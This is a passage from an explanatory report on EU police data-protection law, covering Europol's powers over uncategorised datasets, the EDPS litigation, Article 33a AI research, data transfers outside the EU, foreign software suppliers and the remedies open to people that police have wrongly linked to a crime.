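Europol gets its data mainly from national police forces, but Article 17 also lets it collect personal data from public sources, including the internet. Its analysts could save the figurine listings and the news report about the dealer without waiting for a country to send them. They would still need a purpose for the search and a category for each person. Listing an antique vase for sale does not make someone a suspect, so Article 17 does not let Europol keep a permanent file on everyone who sells antiquities.

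Article 30 sets a stricter test for special categories of data and for data about victims, witnesses and children. Europol may process such data only where strictly necessary and proportionate. It also may not select a group of people solely by a characteristic such as ethnic origin, so an analyst could not pull out every escort advert that mentioned a particular ethnicity.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises Europol and can inspect how it applies these limits. In one inspection, the EDPS examined whether Europol's facial-recognition system met the requirements of strict necessity and proportionality, and how Europol logged its searches of the Schengen Information System, a shared European database of police and border alerts (*Executive summary of the Europol inspection report*, 2026).

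Article 26 covers data from companies and other private parties. Before 2022, Europol could take this data only through a national unit or a foreign contact point or authority, and could use it only to work out who should handle the case. Europol may now also add its own analysis, according to the European Commission's evaluation of the 2022 amendment, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025).

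Suppose a payment company notices that one person is receiving money for figurines through accounts in three countries. The company could send the records straight to Europol, which could compare them with its own data and forward the results to the countries concerned. The GDPR would still govern the company's decision to send them. If Europol needed more records, it could ask a country to obtain them under national law, but it could not order the company to hand them over.

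### Whose data Europol may use

Annex II to the regulation lists the categories of people whose data Europol may process for each purpose. One purpose is cross-checking, in which Europol compares identifying data, such as names and fingerprints, to find links between cases. Another is operational analysis, in which it combines a wider range of data to support investigations.

| Person | Cross-checking | Operational analysis |
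|---|---|---|
| Suspected or convicted of an offence Europol covers | Yes | Yes |
| Likely to commit such an offence, judging by specific facts | Yes | Yes |
| Contact or associate of a suspect, convicted person or likely offender | No | Yes, to clarify the relationship |
| Victim, witness or informant | No | Yes, with fewer kinds of data |
| No known role | Only in exceptional cases under Article 18a | Only under Article 18a |

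Network analysis finds people by following connections, so many of the people it finds will be contacts rather than suspects. If police suspected the seller of smuggling, Europol could process data on the director as a contact of the seller. Country D's police file would not be enough, because it records the director only as a burglary victim.

Annex II requires Europol to clarify a contact's relationship with the suspect as soon as possible. If there is none, Europol must erase the contact's data without delay. In the example, it would have to erase the data if the seller's username belonged to someone with no connection to the director.

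Europol may carry out operational analysis only within defined projects. For each project, the executive director sets the purpose, the categories of people and data, and the storage period, and informs the European Data Protection Supervisor. Only authorised staff may use the data. Moving data from a project on human trafficking to one on cultural goods requires a separate check that this is necessary and proportionate, so analysts can't simply run a network-analysis tool across every file Europol holds.

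As in exchanges between national police forces, the provider of the data can restrict their use further. Under Article 19, a country decides the purposes for which Europol may process its data, and may limit who sees them or who receives them next. Europol needs the country's permission to use them for any other purpose.

Europol must review at least every three years whether it still needs the data. If nobody decides to keep them, it must erase them automatically.

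### The dispute over large datasets

These categories work well for a file on one suspect but badly for a seized phone, because police often can't tell whose data it contains until they analyse it. According to the European Commission, analysing one phone can take up to three days even with partly automated tools, and police may seize hundreds in a single investigation.

The 2016 regulation required Europol to categorise people before it analysed their data, and generally barred it from storing data on anyone who fitted no category. Countries sent it large datasets anyway, and Europol kept them without completing the categorisation.

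The EDPS opened an inquiry in 2019, after Europol's then executive director, Catherine De Bolle, reported problems with the agency's data analysis. It formally admonished Europol in September 2020, but the two could not agree on whether Europol could keep uncategorised data for three years, as Europol thought, or only six months, as the EDPS thought. The regulation allowed six months for checking whether data were relevant to Europol's tasks, but gave no separate period for categorising the people in them.

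On 3 January 2022 the EDPS issued a decision against Europol. It found that the agency had infringed the regulation by keeping large datasets without categorising the people in them. It ordered Europol to finish categorising the people in new datasets within six months and erase whatever remained uncategorised. For datasets Europol already held, it allowed 12 months.

Europol had a practical argument, since six months might not be enough to sort the data on phones from a large trafficking case. But the data included people who had only been in contact with a suspect, and without a deadline Europol could have kept their messages and locations indefinitely.

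### How the 2022 amendment changed the rules

EU lawmakers changed the regulation before the 12 months were over. Regulation (EU) 2022/991 entered into force on 28 June 2022 and gave Europol two ways to handle uncategorised data.

Article 18(6a) lets Europol categorise people after it has received the data. It has 18 months to do this, or up to three years in justified cases. During that time it may use the data only to work out which category each person belongs to. This can include comparing the data with data it already holds.

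Article 18a goes further by letting Europol analyse data on people who fit none of the categories. Three conditions apply:

- A national authority, Eurojust or the European Public Prosecutor's Office has sent the data for a specific, ongoing investigation.
- That body has asked Europol for support.
- Europol has concluded that it cannot do the analysis without the uncategorised data.

Europol may keep the data for as long as it supports the investigation. If the provider of the data asks, Europol may store them until the court proceedings end, so that others can check how Europol reached its results.

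Phones seized from a human-trafficking ring might contain messages from victims, customers, landlords and relatives. Under Article 18(6a), Europol would have to sort these people into categories before using their data in the investigation. Under Article 18a, it could map the whole network without sorting them first. Article 18a suits an AI network tool much better, because the tool can help find out who played which part. But a victim's sister could then appear in the analysis merely because she phoned the victim.

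The amendment also added Articles 74a and 74b, which let countries retroactively authorise Europol to process large datasets they had sent before June 2022 (Wahl, 2023, *General Court*). Europol could therefore keep data that the EDPS had ordered it to categorise or erase by January 2023.

### How the court challenge ended

On 16 September 2022, the EDPS asked the EU courts to annul both articles. It objected that they retroactively allowed the processing of data that Europol had stored outside a clear legal framework, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*.

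The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the case a year later without considering that objection. It did so because the articles did not directly affect the EDPS's own legal situation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor* (2023). The EDPS appealed, and in May 2025 Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona advised the higher court that the EDPS did have a right to sue, as Riehle (2025) reports in *AG*.

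The Court of Justice disagreed with its adviser. It ruled on case C-698/23 P on 17 November 2026, according to a notice by CDE Universitat de València (2026), a European documentation centre. Alexandersson (2026) explains in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös* that the EDPS, unlike the main EU institutions, had to show that the law directly affected its legal position, but failed to. The court did not decide whether the amendment was valid or whether Europol's continued use of the data respected fundamental rights.

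Alexandersson, who writes for a Swedish digital-rights group, objects that protecting other people's data is the EDPS's job. Lawmakers are entitled to change a storage period that a supervisor has enforced. Applying the change to data already under a deletion order is harder to defend, because it gives agencies that face such orders some reason to delay and lobby for a new law instead of complying.

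### Training AI on real police data

The 2022 amendment also lets Europol use operational data (data from real investigations) in its own research projects. A model for linking trafficking records could learn from the misspelt names and incomplete addresses in this data, which artificial data might not reproduce well. The operational data also includes details of victims and of people police wrongly suspected.

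Under Article 33a, Europol must go through these steps:

1. Staff describe the project's aim, explain why it needs personal data, and assess the risks, including bias in the results.
2. The executive director consults Europol's data protection and fundamental rights officers, and decides whether to authorise the project.
3. Europol informs the EDPS before the project starts.
4. Staff copy the data into a separate, protected computer environment, where only authorised people may use them.
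5. Europol erases the copies when the project ends or their storage period runs out.

Europol also needs the consent of whoever provided the data. It may not transfer the data elsewhere, and the research may not lead to any measure or decision affecting the people the data concerns. If a model under development linked the director to a second smuggling case, Europol could not pass that link to investigators. They would have to find the connection again through lawful operational analysis.

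Europol must also document how it trained, tested and validated its algorithms. These records could later help a court or a defence expert examine a tool. Article 33a does not expressly cover personal details that a model has memorised. Erasing the copied files would not remove those details from the model, so Europol would need to test the model for memorised details before releasing it.

The isolated environment, called ODIN, began operating in 2023. Its first project was a tool for removing noise from audio recordings, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The tool would help an investigator listening to an intercepted call, but it does not rank or link people.

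### How often Europol has used the new powers

The European Commission published its evaluation of the new powers on 11 December 2025. It reported wide differences in how often Europol had used them:

| Power | Reported use |
|---|---|
| Categorising people after receiving the data | 653 contributions from EU countries in 2023, 597 in 2024 |
| Analysing uncategorised data for a specific investigation | One case in 2024 |
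| Cooperating with private parties under Article 26 | 26 cases in 2023, 284 in 2024 |
| Using operational data for research | One project in 2025, with three more in preparation |

In 2024, 0.71% of the contributions Europol accepted from EU countries were uncategorised, which implies about 84,000 accepted contributions in all. A message about one suspect counts the same as the contents of hundreds of phones, so the uncategorised share of the data could be far larger than 0.71%.

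Since June 2022, Europol has finished every categorisation within 18 months and has never needed the extension. That weakens its earlier argument for a three-year limit, although the figures don't show whether six months would have been enough. The rise in private-party cases is also hard to interpret, because some of that cooperation was already possible under the old rules.

The Commission found no evidence that the new powers had harmed fundamental rights. It credited Europol's safeguards, but acknowledged that Europol had so far made limited use of the powers. Its evidence came largely from Europol and national governments, which use the powers or benefit from them. The Commission noted that Europol's fundamental rights officer had received no complaints in his first two years. The lack of complaints is weak reassurance, because people rarely learn that their messages were on a suspect's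 phone.

National governments were more worried about delay. Before starting a new type of processing, Europol must assess its risks and normally consult the EDPS. Europol and four countries told the Commission that these procedures took too much time and money, and that Europol went through them by default. Five countries thought Europol applied the data-protection rules too cautiously. Six pointed to the handling of people's requests to see their own data. Europol must now answer these requests even when a country supplied the data.

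Data-protection supervision does create work for Europol, which assigned the equivalent of 25 full-time staff to it in 2023. However, the evaluation does not measure how long the procedures delayed investigations. The regulation also lets Europol begin urgent processing before the EDPS has finished its review if there is an immediate threat. Without evidence that cases suffered, the complaints are a stronger argument for speeding up reviews than for reducing their number.

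### The 2025 amendment on smuggling and human trafficking

In late 2025, EU lawmakers amended the regulation again to support Europol's work on migrant smuggling and human trafficking. The amendment gave a legal basis to the European Centre Against Migrant Smuggling, a unit Europol had run since 2016. It also strengthened countries' duties to share information on these two crimes. Europol can now give investigators more help on the ground and with processing biometric data.

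More information from more countries could help police recognise a recruiter who uses a different name in each. It will also include more data about trafficking victims and smuggled migrants. Europol must still show that processing a victim's data is strictly necessary, and the wider duty to share information does not make a migrant a suspect.

The amendment left the other kinds of trafficking under the general rules, which already require countries to send Europol the information it needs on stolen antiquities, ivory, drugs or firearms. There are exceptions for matters such as national security and ongoing investigations.

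### Allegations about systems without proper controls

In *‘They protect the law while breaking it’* (May 2026), Fotiadis, Zandonini and colleagues alleged that Europol had for years analysed sensitive data in systems that lacked basic legal and technical safeguards. Their joint investigation for Solomon, Correctiv and Computer Weekly supports parts of this account with leaked emails and internal reports, but other parts depend mainly on interviews with former officials.

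The evidence is strongest for the Computer Forensic Network, which Europol set up in 2012 to process difficult material such as data from seized devices. In February 2019 Europol's data protection officer, Daniel Drewer, warned the agency's deputy directors that the network held 99% of Europol's data. He saw signs that staff were using it for all kinds of crime analysis, without the safeguards on Europol's other systems. He also warned that the EDPS might ban the processing, which could nearly shut down Europol's operational work.

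An internal security assessment the same year listed 32 concerns, including weak control over who had privileged access and too little logging. De Bolle reported Drewer's findings to the EDPS that April. Her report led to the dispute over large datasets, although the public argument was mostly about how long Europol could keep the data.

The EDPS found in late 2023 that it still could not always determine whether someone had accessed or changed particular personal data. In February 2026 it told the parliamentary group that scrutinises Europol that it would close its monitoring of the network. Europol had not yet implemented 15 of the 150 recommendations, and some of those concerned core security safeguards.

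These gaps could matter in a trafficking trial. Steven Murdoch, a security engineering professor at University College London, told the reporters that unauthorised changes could destroy the value of information as evidence. If Europol told country A that the seller and the director were linked, the defence could ask for proof that nobody had altered the records behind that link. Without complete logs, Europol might be unable to provide that proof.

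Less is known about a second system, which staff called the "Pressure Cooker". Leaked emails describe an environment that Europol's internet unit ran outside the IT department's control and used to collect open data from the web. In October 2022 a staff member warned senior officials that regulators might soon learn of this "irregular situation". Former officials allege that the system also let staff analyse operational data without the usual legal constraints.

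Europol may collect public web pages under Article 17, but it must still log and protect what it stores. The EDPS told the reporters that Europol had not made it aware of the Pressure Cooker during the inquiry that began in 2019. The EDPS first saw the name in Europol's IT plan for 2022, which used it for a proposed interim system.

Europol denied hiding any systems and called the allegation a misrepresentation of the facts. It said that it had reported its operational systems to the EDPS transparently, that the forensic network had rules on access and logging, and that Europol had been working to replace the network since 2019.

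In July 2026 three human-rights activists, including Frank van der Linde of the Netherlands, asked the EDPS to ban Europol from unlawfully processing personal data. According to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on unlawful Europol processing of personal data*, a former senior official had told reporters that Europol processed van der Linde's data in the Pressure Cooker.

*Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures* (Oren, 2026) reported on 6 November that the EDPS had since opened a fact-finding inquiry into both systems. The EDPS is examining the evidence to decide whether to take further action, and has not found new violations by Europol.

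## What happens when data leave the EU?

Police may send personal data outside the EU if a criminal investigation requires it and the receiving country's law, or an agreement with that country, protects the data well enough. Without that protection, they may still send data in specific situations, such as to save a life. Buying software from a foreign company doesn't necessarily involve sending data abroad, because the data can stay on police computers. But if the company can read the data from abroad, many of the same problems arise.

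Trafficking investigations often need help from outside the EU, because many antiquities, drugs and trafficked people come from there. Suppose the figurines in the example investigation come from country E, a non-EU country that the European Commission has not recognised as protecting police data adequately. The art-crime unit in country A wants to ask country E's police whether looters took the figurines from a known site, and whether the seller bought them from a local digger.

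The first question may need only photographs of the figurines. If nothing in the message relates to an identifiable person, the transfer rules don't apply, so the unit could start with that question. Asking the second question gives country E the seller's name and reveals that European police are investigating.

### The order of the test

Chapter V of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED) sets general conditions for every transfer of data out of the EU. The transfer must be necessary for preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, and the recipient must normally be a foreign authority responsible for that work. If the data came from another EU country, that country must have agreed to the transfer.

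Police must then find a ground for the transfer, looking first for an adequacy decision, then for appropriate safeguards, and finally for an exception. *Article 37 transfers subject to appropriate safeguards*, a chapter on the LED, explains that police can rely on safeguards only if no adequacy decision covers the transfer.

### Adequacy, and the position of the United Kingdom

The European Commission adopts an adequacy decision when it finds that a country's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. It examines the rule of law, the authorities' access to data, independent supervision, and whether people can enforce their rights in court.

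The United Kingdom is the only country with an adequacy decision for police data, according to the European Commission. Japan, for example, has one under the GDPR, but police can't use it. Country E has neither kind of decision, so the unit must try the next legal ground for the transfer.

The Commission renewed the UK adequacy decision on 19 December 2025, after an opinion from the EDPB (2025) and a review of changes to British data-protection law. The renewal runs until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). Police in EU countries can therefore send a dealer's name to British police without further authorisation (Wahl, *Commission Renewed Adequacy Decisions for Data Transfers to the UK*, 2026). They still need a lawful purpose and the consent of any other EU country that supplied the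 data.

If a country's protection gets worse, the Commission must suspend, amend or repeal its decision as far as necessary. The change is not retroactive, so it does not bring back data that police have already sent. The Netherlands wants to be able to end police data-sharing with trusted non-EU countries after a "radical change of regime", according to Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026). That would stop new transfers, but the new government would still have the old files unless the agreement required it to delete them and it complied.

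### Appropriate safeguards

Article 37 allows two kinds of safeguards. One is a legally binding instrument, such as a treaty with data-protection rules. The EU concluded such a treaty with Ecuador in March 2026, under the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/828* (2026), but the treaty covers cooperation with Europol. A national drugs squad can't treat it as its own agreement with Ecuador, although the LED's preamble lets the squad take it into account when assessing the risks.

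The other kind is the police force's own assessment that appropriate safeguards exist. The EDPB's guidelines (2024) require a careful analysis of the foreign country's law and practice. Under the LED's preamble, police should also consider confidentiality, limits on further use, and whether the data could contribute to a death sentence or cruel treatment. The risk of a death sentence is especially important in drugs cases, because some countries execute people for drug trafficking.

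For the figurine request, the unit would need to know whether country E's police may use the seller's name for other purposes, and whether they follow their own rules. An officer's promise would not be enough if it didn't bind other agencies there. When the force transfers data on the basis of its own assessments, it must tell its supervisory authority what categories of data it transfers and document each transfer.

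This is a lot of work to answer one question about figurines. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, national governments have said that the LED's transfer rules were among their main concerns about the directive. A police force could reduce the work by assessing each country once and updating the result, so that officers only have to check what is unusual about their case.

### Exceptions for particular situations

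If country E offers no appropriate safeguards, Article 38 still allows transfers that are necessary for one of these reasons:

- to protect someone's vital interests
- to protect the legitimate interests of the person the data concern, if national law allows it
- to prevent an immediate and serious threat to a country's public security
- to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime in an individual case
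- to establish, exercise or defend a related legal claim in an individual case

The figurine request could fall under the exception for individual cases, since it concerns one seller and one group of objects. But police cannot use that exception if the fundamental rights of the person whose data they would send override the public interest in the transfer. If country E's police tortured suspects, recovering the figurines could hardly justify giving them the digger's name.

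A trafficking victim's name needs particular care when it is sent outside the EU, because her recruiter may have friends in the local police and her family may still live nearby. Investigators could first ask about the recruiter's telephone number without mentioning her. If she is missing and in danger, the vital-interests exception may justify naming her.

According to the preamble, police must interpret these exceptions narrowly and may not use them for frequent or large-scale transfers. The unit could therefore send country E a few facts about the seller, but not a monthly copy of its network graph.

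Supervisory authorities rarely check how police use these exceptions. The EDPB (2026) collected answers from authorities in all 27 EU countries for January 2022 to August 2025, and 26 had not investigated any transfers based on exceptions. The one authority that had investigated such transfers found no violations but did find gaps in the documentation. Complaints are unlikely to reveal problems either, because few people learn that police have sent their names abroad. Only two authorities had received complaints about transfers.

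### Asking a company abroad

Police normally contact a foreign company through the authorities in its country. Article 39 allows EU countries to let their police send data directly to a recipient abroad, such as a marketplace, in individual and specific cases. The transfer must be strictly necessary, and the fundamental rights of the person whose data are sent must not override the public interest in the transfer. Police must also judge that going through the foreign authority would be ineffective or inappropriate, particularly because it would take too long.

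Suppose a trafficker has threatened a woman and advertised her on a website based in country E. If the police there take weeks to answer, asking the site directly who runs the account may be the only way to find her in time. A routine question about a figurine seller would rarely meet this test.

Police must tell the company the purposes for which it may use the data. They must also inform country E's police without undue delay, unless that would be ineffective or inappropriate, for instance because an officer there might warn the trafficker. The force must document the transfer and inform its supervisory authority.

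Article 39 removes only the requirement that the recipient be a law-enforcement authority. The rest of the LED still applies, which suggests that police also need an adequacy decision, safeguards or an exception. Article 39 doesn't oblige the company to answer.

### Country D's consent and onward transfer

The unit needs country D's authorisation before it can send country E information that country D supplied about the director. It may send the information without authorisation only if the transfer is necessary to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security or to an EU country's essential interests, and it can't get authorisation in time. It must then tell country D without delay.

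This exception is narrower than the one for vital interests. A threat to one trafficked woman clearly concerns her vital interests but may not endanger public security. Police who hold another EU country's information about her should therefore ask that country for consent as soon as they think they may need to send the information outside the EU.

To pass the seller's name to country F, another non-EU country, country E would need permission from the authority in country A that sent the name, or from another competent authority there. The authority deciding must consider how serious the crime is, why the name was originally sent, and how well country F would protect the data.

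Article 35 does not explicitly require country D to approve this second transfer, even if the data originally came from country D. Country D should therefore state, when it first consents, whether country E may share the data further. As in exchanges within the EU, these conditions need to stay attached to the record and to any score that depends on it.

### INTERPOL

INTERPOL is an international organisation through which police in 196 countries exchange information. When EU police send it personal data, the LED's transfer rules apply. No adequacy decision covers INTERPOL, so police must rely on safeguards or an exception. They should also limit which countries can see a message, since one sent to every member would reach governments with very different standards.

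An INTERPOL red notice is a request to locate and provisionally arrest someone. In *WS v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (C-505/19), the CJEU held in 2021 that EU police may generally process the data in a red notice until a final judicial decision establishes that the person has already been tried for the same acts. The court did not decide whether INTERPOL's data protection is adequate.

On 2 December 2026, INTERPOL's General Assembly approved a new cooperation agreement with the EU. It covers Europol, Eurojust, the border agency Frontex and the European Public Prosecutor's Office, according to INTERPOL (2026), and sets conditions for collecting, using and accessing data. Europol's cooperation with INTERPOL has so far rested on an arrangement from 2001, as Riehle's *Europol and Interpol Agree on Key Joint Operational Priorities* (2026) explains. The art-crime unit belongs to a national force,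 so it would still need its own ground under the LED. (EU agencies have separate transfer rules, which a proposal published by the Council of the EU would consolidate.)

### The United States and visa-free travel

Since 2017, the EU–US Umbrella Agreement has protected data that police and prosecutors exchange across the Atlantic. It does not authorise transfers, so each transfer needs another legal basis. This may be a mutual legal assistance treaty or an agreement on preventing and combating serious crime, both of which eucrim mentions. If the unit wanted a New York gallery's sales records, for example, a prosecutor would normally request them under a mutual legal assistance treaty.

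The current talks concern a different use of police data. In 2022 the United States announced that countries wanting visa-free travel must agree to an Enhanced Border Security Partnership. The partnership would let the US Department of Homeland Security access national biometric records to screen travellers and immigrants, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2025). The United States expects the partnerships to be operating by 31 December 2026.

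The Council authorised negotiations in December 2025, and on 10 September 2026 the European Commission presented an agreed text for approval. Cuomo (2026) reports in *EU–US* that under the text each country would still have to make its own agreement with the United States before any exchange. US officials could check identities automatically and ask for more information if they had reason to believe that a traveller posed a serious and genuine risk to public security or public order. The text requires independent oversight, access to the courts and yearly reviews of storage periods.

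As of 28 September, the Council and the European Parliament still had to approve the agreement, according to the European Parliament's *Enhanced Border Security Partnership* (2026). Denmark and Ireland are not taking part.

A common framework has an advantage, because countries negotiating alone might accept weaker safeguards to keep visa-free travel. But the same pressure could make it hard for them to suspend access to the data later if the United States broke the rules. Walther's *EU weighs giving US data for fewer travel restrictions* (2026) reports that the EDPS has warned that the deal would set an important precedent. The campaign network EDRi objects to the deal in *The EU is about to sell our most sensitive data* (2026).

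The partnership is for border screening, so it would not help the unit obtain evidence about the figurines, but it could still affect people in trafficking files. If a linking tool's error led to the director being listed as a smuggler in a database that country D opened to the US, the director could be refused entry at the US border. That would depend on which databases country D's agreement covered.

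### When the software supplier is foreign

When a police force sends a name to country E, another authority receives it and will use it for its own investigation. A software supplier, by contrast, is normally only a processor, which acts on the force's instructions. If the force runs the program on its own computers and the supplier can't access them, no data leave the EU, whoever owns the supplier.

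If the supplier's engineers log in from outside the EU to fix a fault, they may see case files. The EDPB's GDPR guidelines treat such remote access by a separate company as a transfer, and the same reasoning probably applies under the LED. The LED generally requires the recipient to be a law-enforcement authority. Article 39 allows exceptions only in individual and specific cases, so it would be a weak basis for permanent remote support.

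The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data in their possession, custody or control in response to a valid order, even if the data are stored abroad. Storing data in a European data centre therefore does not by itself prevent disclosure if a US company controls the data. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation likewise applies regardless of where a service stores its data.

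Ownership is only a rough guide to this risk. A European company with business in the United States may also fall under US jurisdiction, while a US company that has no access to a force's data has nothing to hand over. Police can reduce the risk in several ways:

| Measure | What it helps prevent | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Police-run servers with no outside connection | The supplier copying data remotely | Software updates and visiting engineers |
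| Encryption with keys that only police hold | A cloud company reading stored files | Software usually has to decrypt data to analyse them |
| Support staff and hosting in the EU | Routine access from abroad | A foreign order to the parent company |
| A contract requiring the supplier to report and challenge orders | Voluntary or unnoticed disclosure | Foreign law may forbid a warning or compel disclosure |
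| Independent code review and access logs | Hidden access | Flaws that the reviewers miss |

The LED already requires a contract that binds the supplier to the force's instructions and makes it delete or return the data when the service ends. The supplier also needs the force's written permission before using subcontractors. This matters because a European software firm may rent its servers from a US cloud company.

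The German state of Hesse bought Palantir's software for its hessenDATA platform, which had no direct connection to the internet. This made it much harder for Palantir to retrieve case files from abroad. But the German Federal Constitutional Court pointed out in its 2023 judgment that software from private companies or other states carries a risk of unnoticed manipulation or access by third parties. The lack of a direct internet connection doesn't show what the code does or what a visiting engineer can see.

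When its licence ends in 2027, Hesse could require whichever supplier it chooses to accept supervised maintenance and an independent code review, and to make the state's records exportable in a format that other software can read. Exportable records would let police keep their case files if they left a supplier because its country's law or government had changed.

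## Who checks these systems, and what can a wrongly linked person do?

A person whom police have wrongly linked to a crime can ask to see the data and have the error corrected or deleted. Police may refuse to disclose the data if doing so would harm an investigation. The person can then ask the supervisory authority, the independent body that enforces data-protection law, to check the file, and can challenge the result in court. These rights are hard to use because people often don't know that police hold data about them, and many supervisory authorities are short of staff.

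### A dealer and a namesake

Suppose a smuggler in country A's police files has the same name as a dealer who lives in country B. Country A's tool treats them as one person, and the art-crime unit sends the merged record to police in countries B and D. Customs officers in country B then start opening the dealer's parcels.

The dealer may never receive an explanation. Article 13 of the LED requires police to publish general information, such as who controls the data and how to contact them. Police must give individuals further information only in "specific cases", which the directive doesn't define. Hamburg requires police to inform people whose data they have collected secretly, as Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues report, but French and Bulgarian law leave the circumstances unclear.

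The dealer can still ask the police for access to any personal data they hold. Under Article 14, the police must confirm whether they hold data about the dealer and, if so, provide access to it. They must also say who has received the data and what they know about its source. The LED sets no fixed deadline for an answer, but many authorities answer most requests within about a month, according to the Council of the EU's *Council position and findings on the evaluation and review* (2025), which draws on comments from national governments.

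Article 16 gives the dealer a right to have inaccurate data corrected and unlawfully held data erased. Here the news report may be quoted correctly and the smuggler's conviction may be genuine, so the error lies in the link between them. The dealer should therefore ask police to separate the two people's records. If police can't establish whether the link is right, they must restrict its use, which should include leaving it out of any ranking.

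Police also need to record that the dealer and the smuggler are different people, or the software may link them again the next time it runs. They must check the dealer's identity carefully before answering, because they could otherwise disclose the smuggler's conviction to a stranger.

### Correcting the copies in two other countries

If country A corrects the record, the LED requires it to notify countries B and D, which must then correct their copies. If police in country B find the error first, they must tell country A, which supplied the record. One successful correction request should therefore correct all three files.

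This works only if country A knows who received the record and the recipients can find everything they based on it. If an officer in country D wrote "convicted smuggler" in a separate report without mentioning country A, correcting the original message would not correct that report.

The dealer can also make a request in each of the three countries, under that country's own law. Country B might show the dealer the record, while country D might allow only a check by its supervisory authority. If the dealer complains to country B's supervisory authority about country A's police, that authority must pass the complaint to the competent authority in country A.

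When one police force withdraws data, other agencies can still keep their copies. In 2018, Dutch police sent a political activist's data to German police and Europol, labelling him a potential terrorist. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, the Dutch police later withdrew the data but did not properly inform Europol, which kept them. When the activist asked Europol for access, the Dutch police suggested deleting the data to avoid disclosing them. Europol deleted them, though they remained retrievable. The EDPS warned that permanent deletion would have been a serious infringement.

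A wrongly linked person should ask for access to the data before asking for deletion. Once the data are deleted, it is much harder to find out who received them or to prove that the error caused harm.

### When a supervisory authority checks instead

If police refuse access, they must normally explain why in writing, but they may omit the reasons if giving them would defeat the purpose of the refusal. Under Article 17, the dealer can then request access through the supervisory authority, which checks whether the processing is lawful and can order corrections. The authority must at least tell the dealer that it has made all the necessary checks and that the dealer can go to court.

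Such a reply might mean that the authority corrected a serious error, or that it found no data at all. The leading case on whether such a reply is enough is *Ligue des droits humains v Organe de contrôle de l'information policière* (C-333/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in 2023.

In 2016 a part-time charity worker, whom the court calls BA, wanted to help set up installations for an event in Brussels. Belgium's National Security Authority refused him security clearance because data it had received showed he had attended ten demonstrations since 2007. In 2020 his lawyer asked the supervisory body for Belgian police data to get him access to his data. More than four months later, it replied only that it had made the necessary checks and that any data needing correction or deletion had been dealt with, because Belgian law did not let it say more.

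The CJEU held that closing such a check is a legally binding decision, so BA must be able to challenge it in court. It upheld the minimum reply in Article 17 but found that this reply is not enough in every case. If secrecy doesn't prevent it and the person needs more information to defend their rights, national law must allow a fuller answer. As far as possible, national law must also leave the authority some discretion to disclose at least a brief result and any corrections, after discussing confidentially with police what it can safely reveal.

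If the authority can give only the minimum reply, a court must be able to examine the evidence and reasoning behind the authority's check. The court must also see the reasons police recorded for refusing access. In the dealer's case, a judge could notice that the smuggler has a different date of birth. The dealer might never see that file, so submitting proof of birth date and past addresses from the start would help.

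Belgium has been slow to change. The Brussels Court of Appeal ruled in 2025 that only the legislature could introduce direct access, according to the EDPB, and the supervisory body still gives the standard reply. Advocate General Medina had advised that a blanket exemption from direct access was incompatible with EU law (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-333/22*, 2023), but the CJEU's formal ruling did not decide that point. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues write that the CJEU declared Belgium's access rules contrary to the LED, but the ruling did not go that far.

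### What the supervisory authorities report

On 15 January 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted its contribution to the European Commission's evaluation of the Law Enforcement Directive (LED). The 27 countries' answers cover complaints, powers, staffing and data transfers abroad from January 2022 to 31 August 2025.

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Complaints | More than in the previous review in 11 countries, fewer in 15 |
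| Requests for indirect checks | More in 9 countries, fewer in 9 |
| Prior consultation on new police systems | Used in 16 countries, not used in 11 |
| Temporary or permanent limits on processing | 18 cases, 11 of them in Belgium |
| Power to impose fines | 16 authorities have it, 11 do not |
| Resources for work on the LED | 17 authorities call them insufficient |
| Help between authorities | 23 met no obstacles |

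Access and correction were among the most common subjects of complaint for 21 authorities. As with transfers, fewer complaints need not mean fewer violations.

**Prior consultation.** Nine authorities had advised on new technologies such as AI and facial recognition. In 11 countries, police consulted nobody for more than three and a half years. They may have introduced no high-risk systems, or may have failed to recognise them. Greek police, for example, did not at first carry out an impact assessment for mobile devices that identify faces and fingerprints, according to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues. The Council of the EU says uncertainty about what counts as high risk may also lead to unnecessary consultations. A list of systems that require consultation would help with both problems, but only eight authorities have one.

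**Corrective powers.** The 18 limits on processing do not include warnings or orders to comply, and some authorities say police fix problems without an order. But one authority admitted that it sometimes took no measures when a police system could not fully comply with the law, because police absolutely needed the system. A network-analysis tool could become equally hard to stop once hundreds of investigations rely on it, so it is especially important to check the tool before police start using it.

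Most authorities consider their investigative powers effective, but six had difficulty using them. One reported that police systems had deleted logs before it could investigate past violations. The dealer would need such logs to find out who had opened or received the false record. Five authorities also said they could not supervise public prosecutors, so the dealer may have less protection once the file reaches a prosecutor.

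Belgium's police-data body has eight or nine people available to oversee 178 local forces (about 20 per person), the federal police and several other bodies. Across the EU, 16 authorities reported inadequate IT resources and nine reported insufficient expertise in police technology. An authority without that expertise could read the dealer's file but might struggle to work out why the software treated two people as one.

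The 23 positive answers about cooperation offer limited reassurance, because an authority that rarely asks for help meets few obstacles. Authorities have no dedicated channel for requests under the LED and mainly use the EU's Internal Market Information system, which was not designed for this work. This makes it difficult for the EDPB to count the requests accurately.

The replies also have gaps. The EDPB gives complaint numbers for only 24 countries, and Germany's do not always include every German authority. One authority could not separate complaints about police data from others. The authorities assessed their own powers and resources, and those asking for larger budgets have a reason to call their resources inadequate. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), which covers all EU countries, also identifies challenges in supervision and in the resources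 of data protection officers, who monitor compliance inside police forces.

### What EDRi found in five countries

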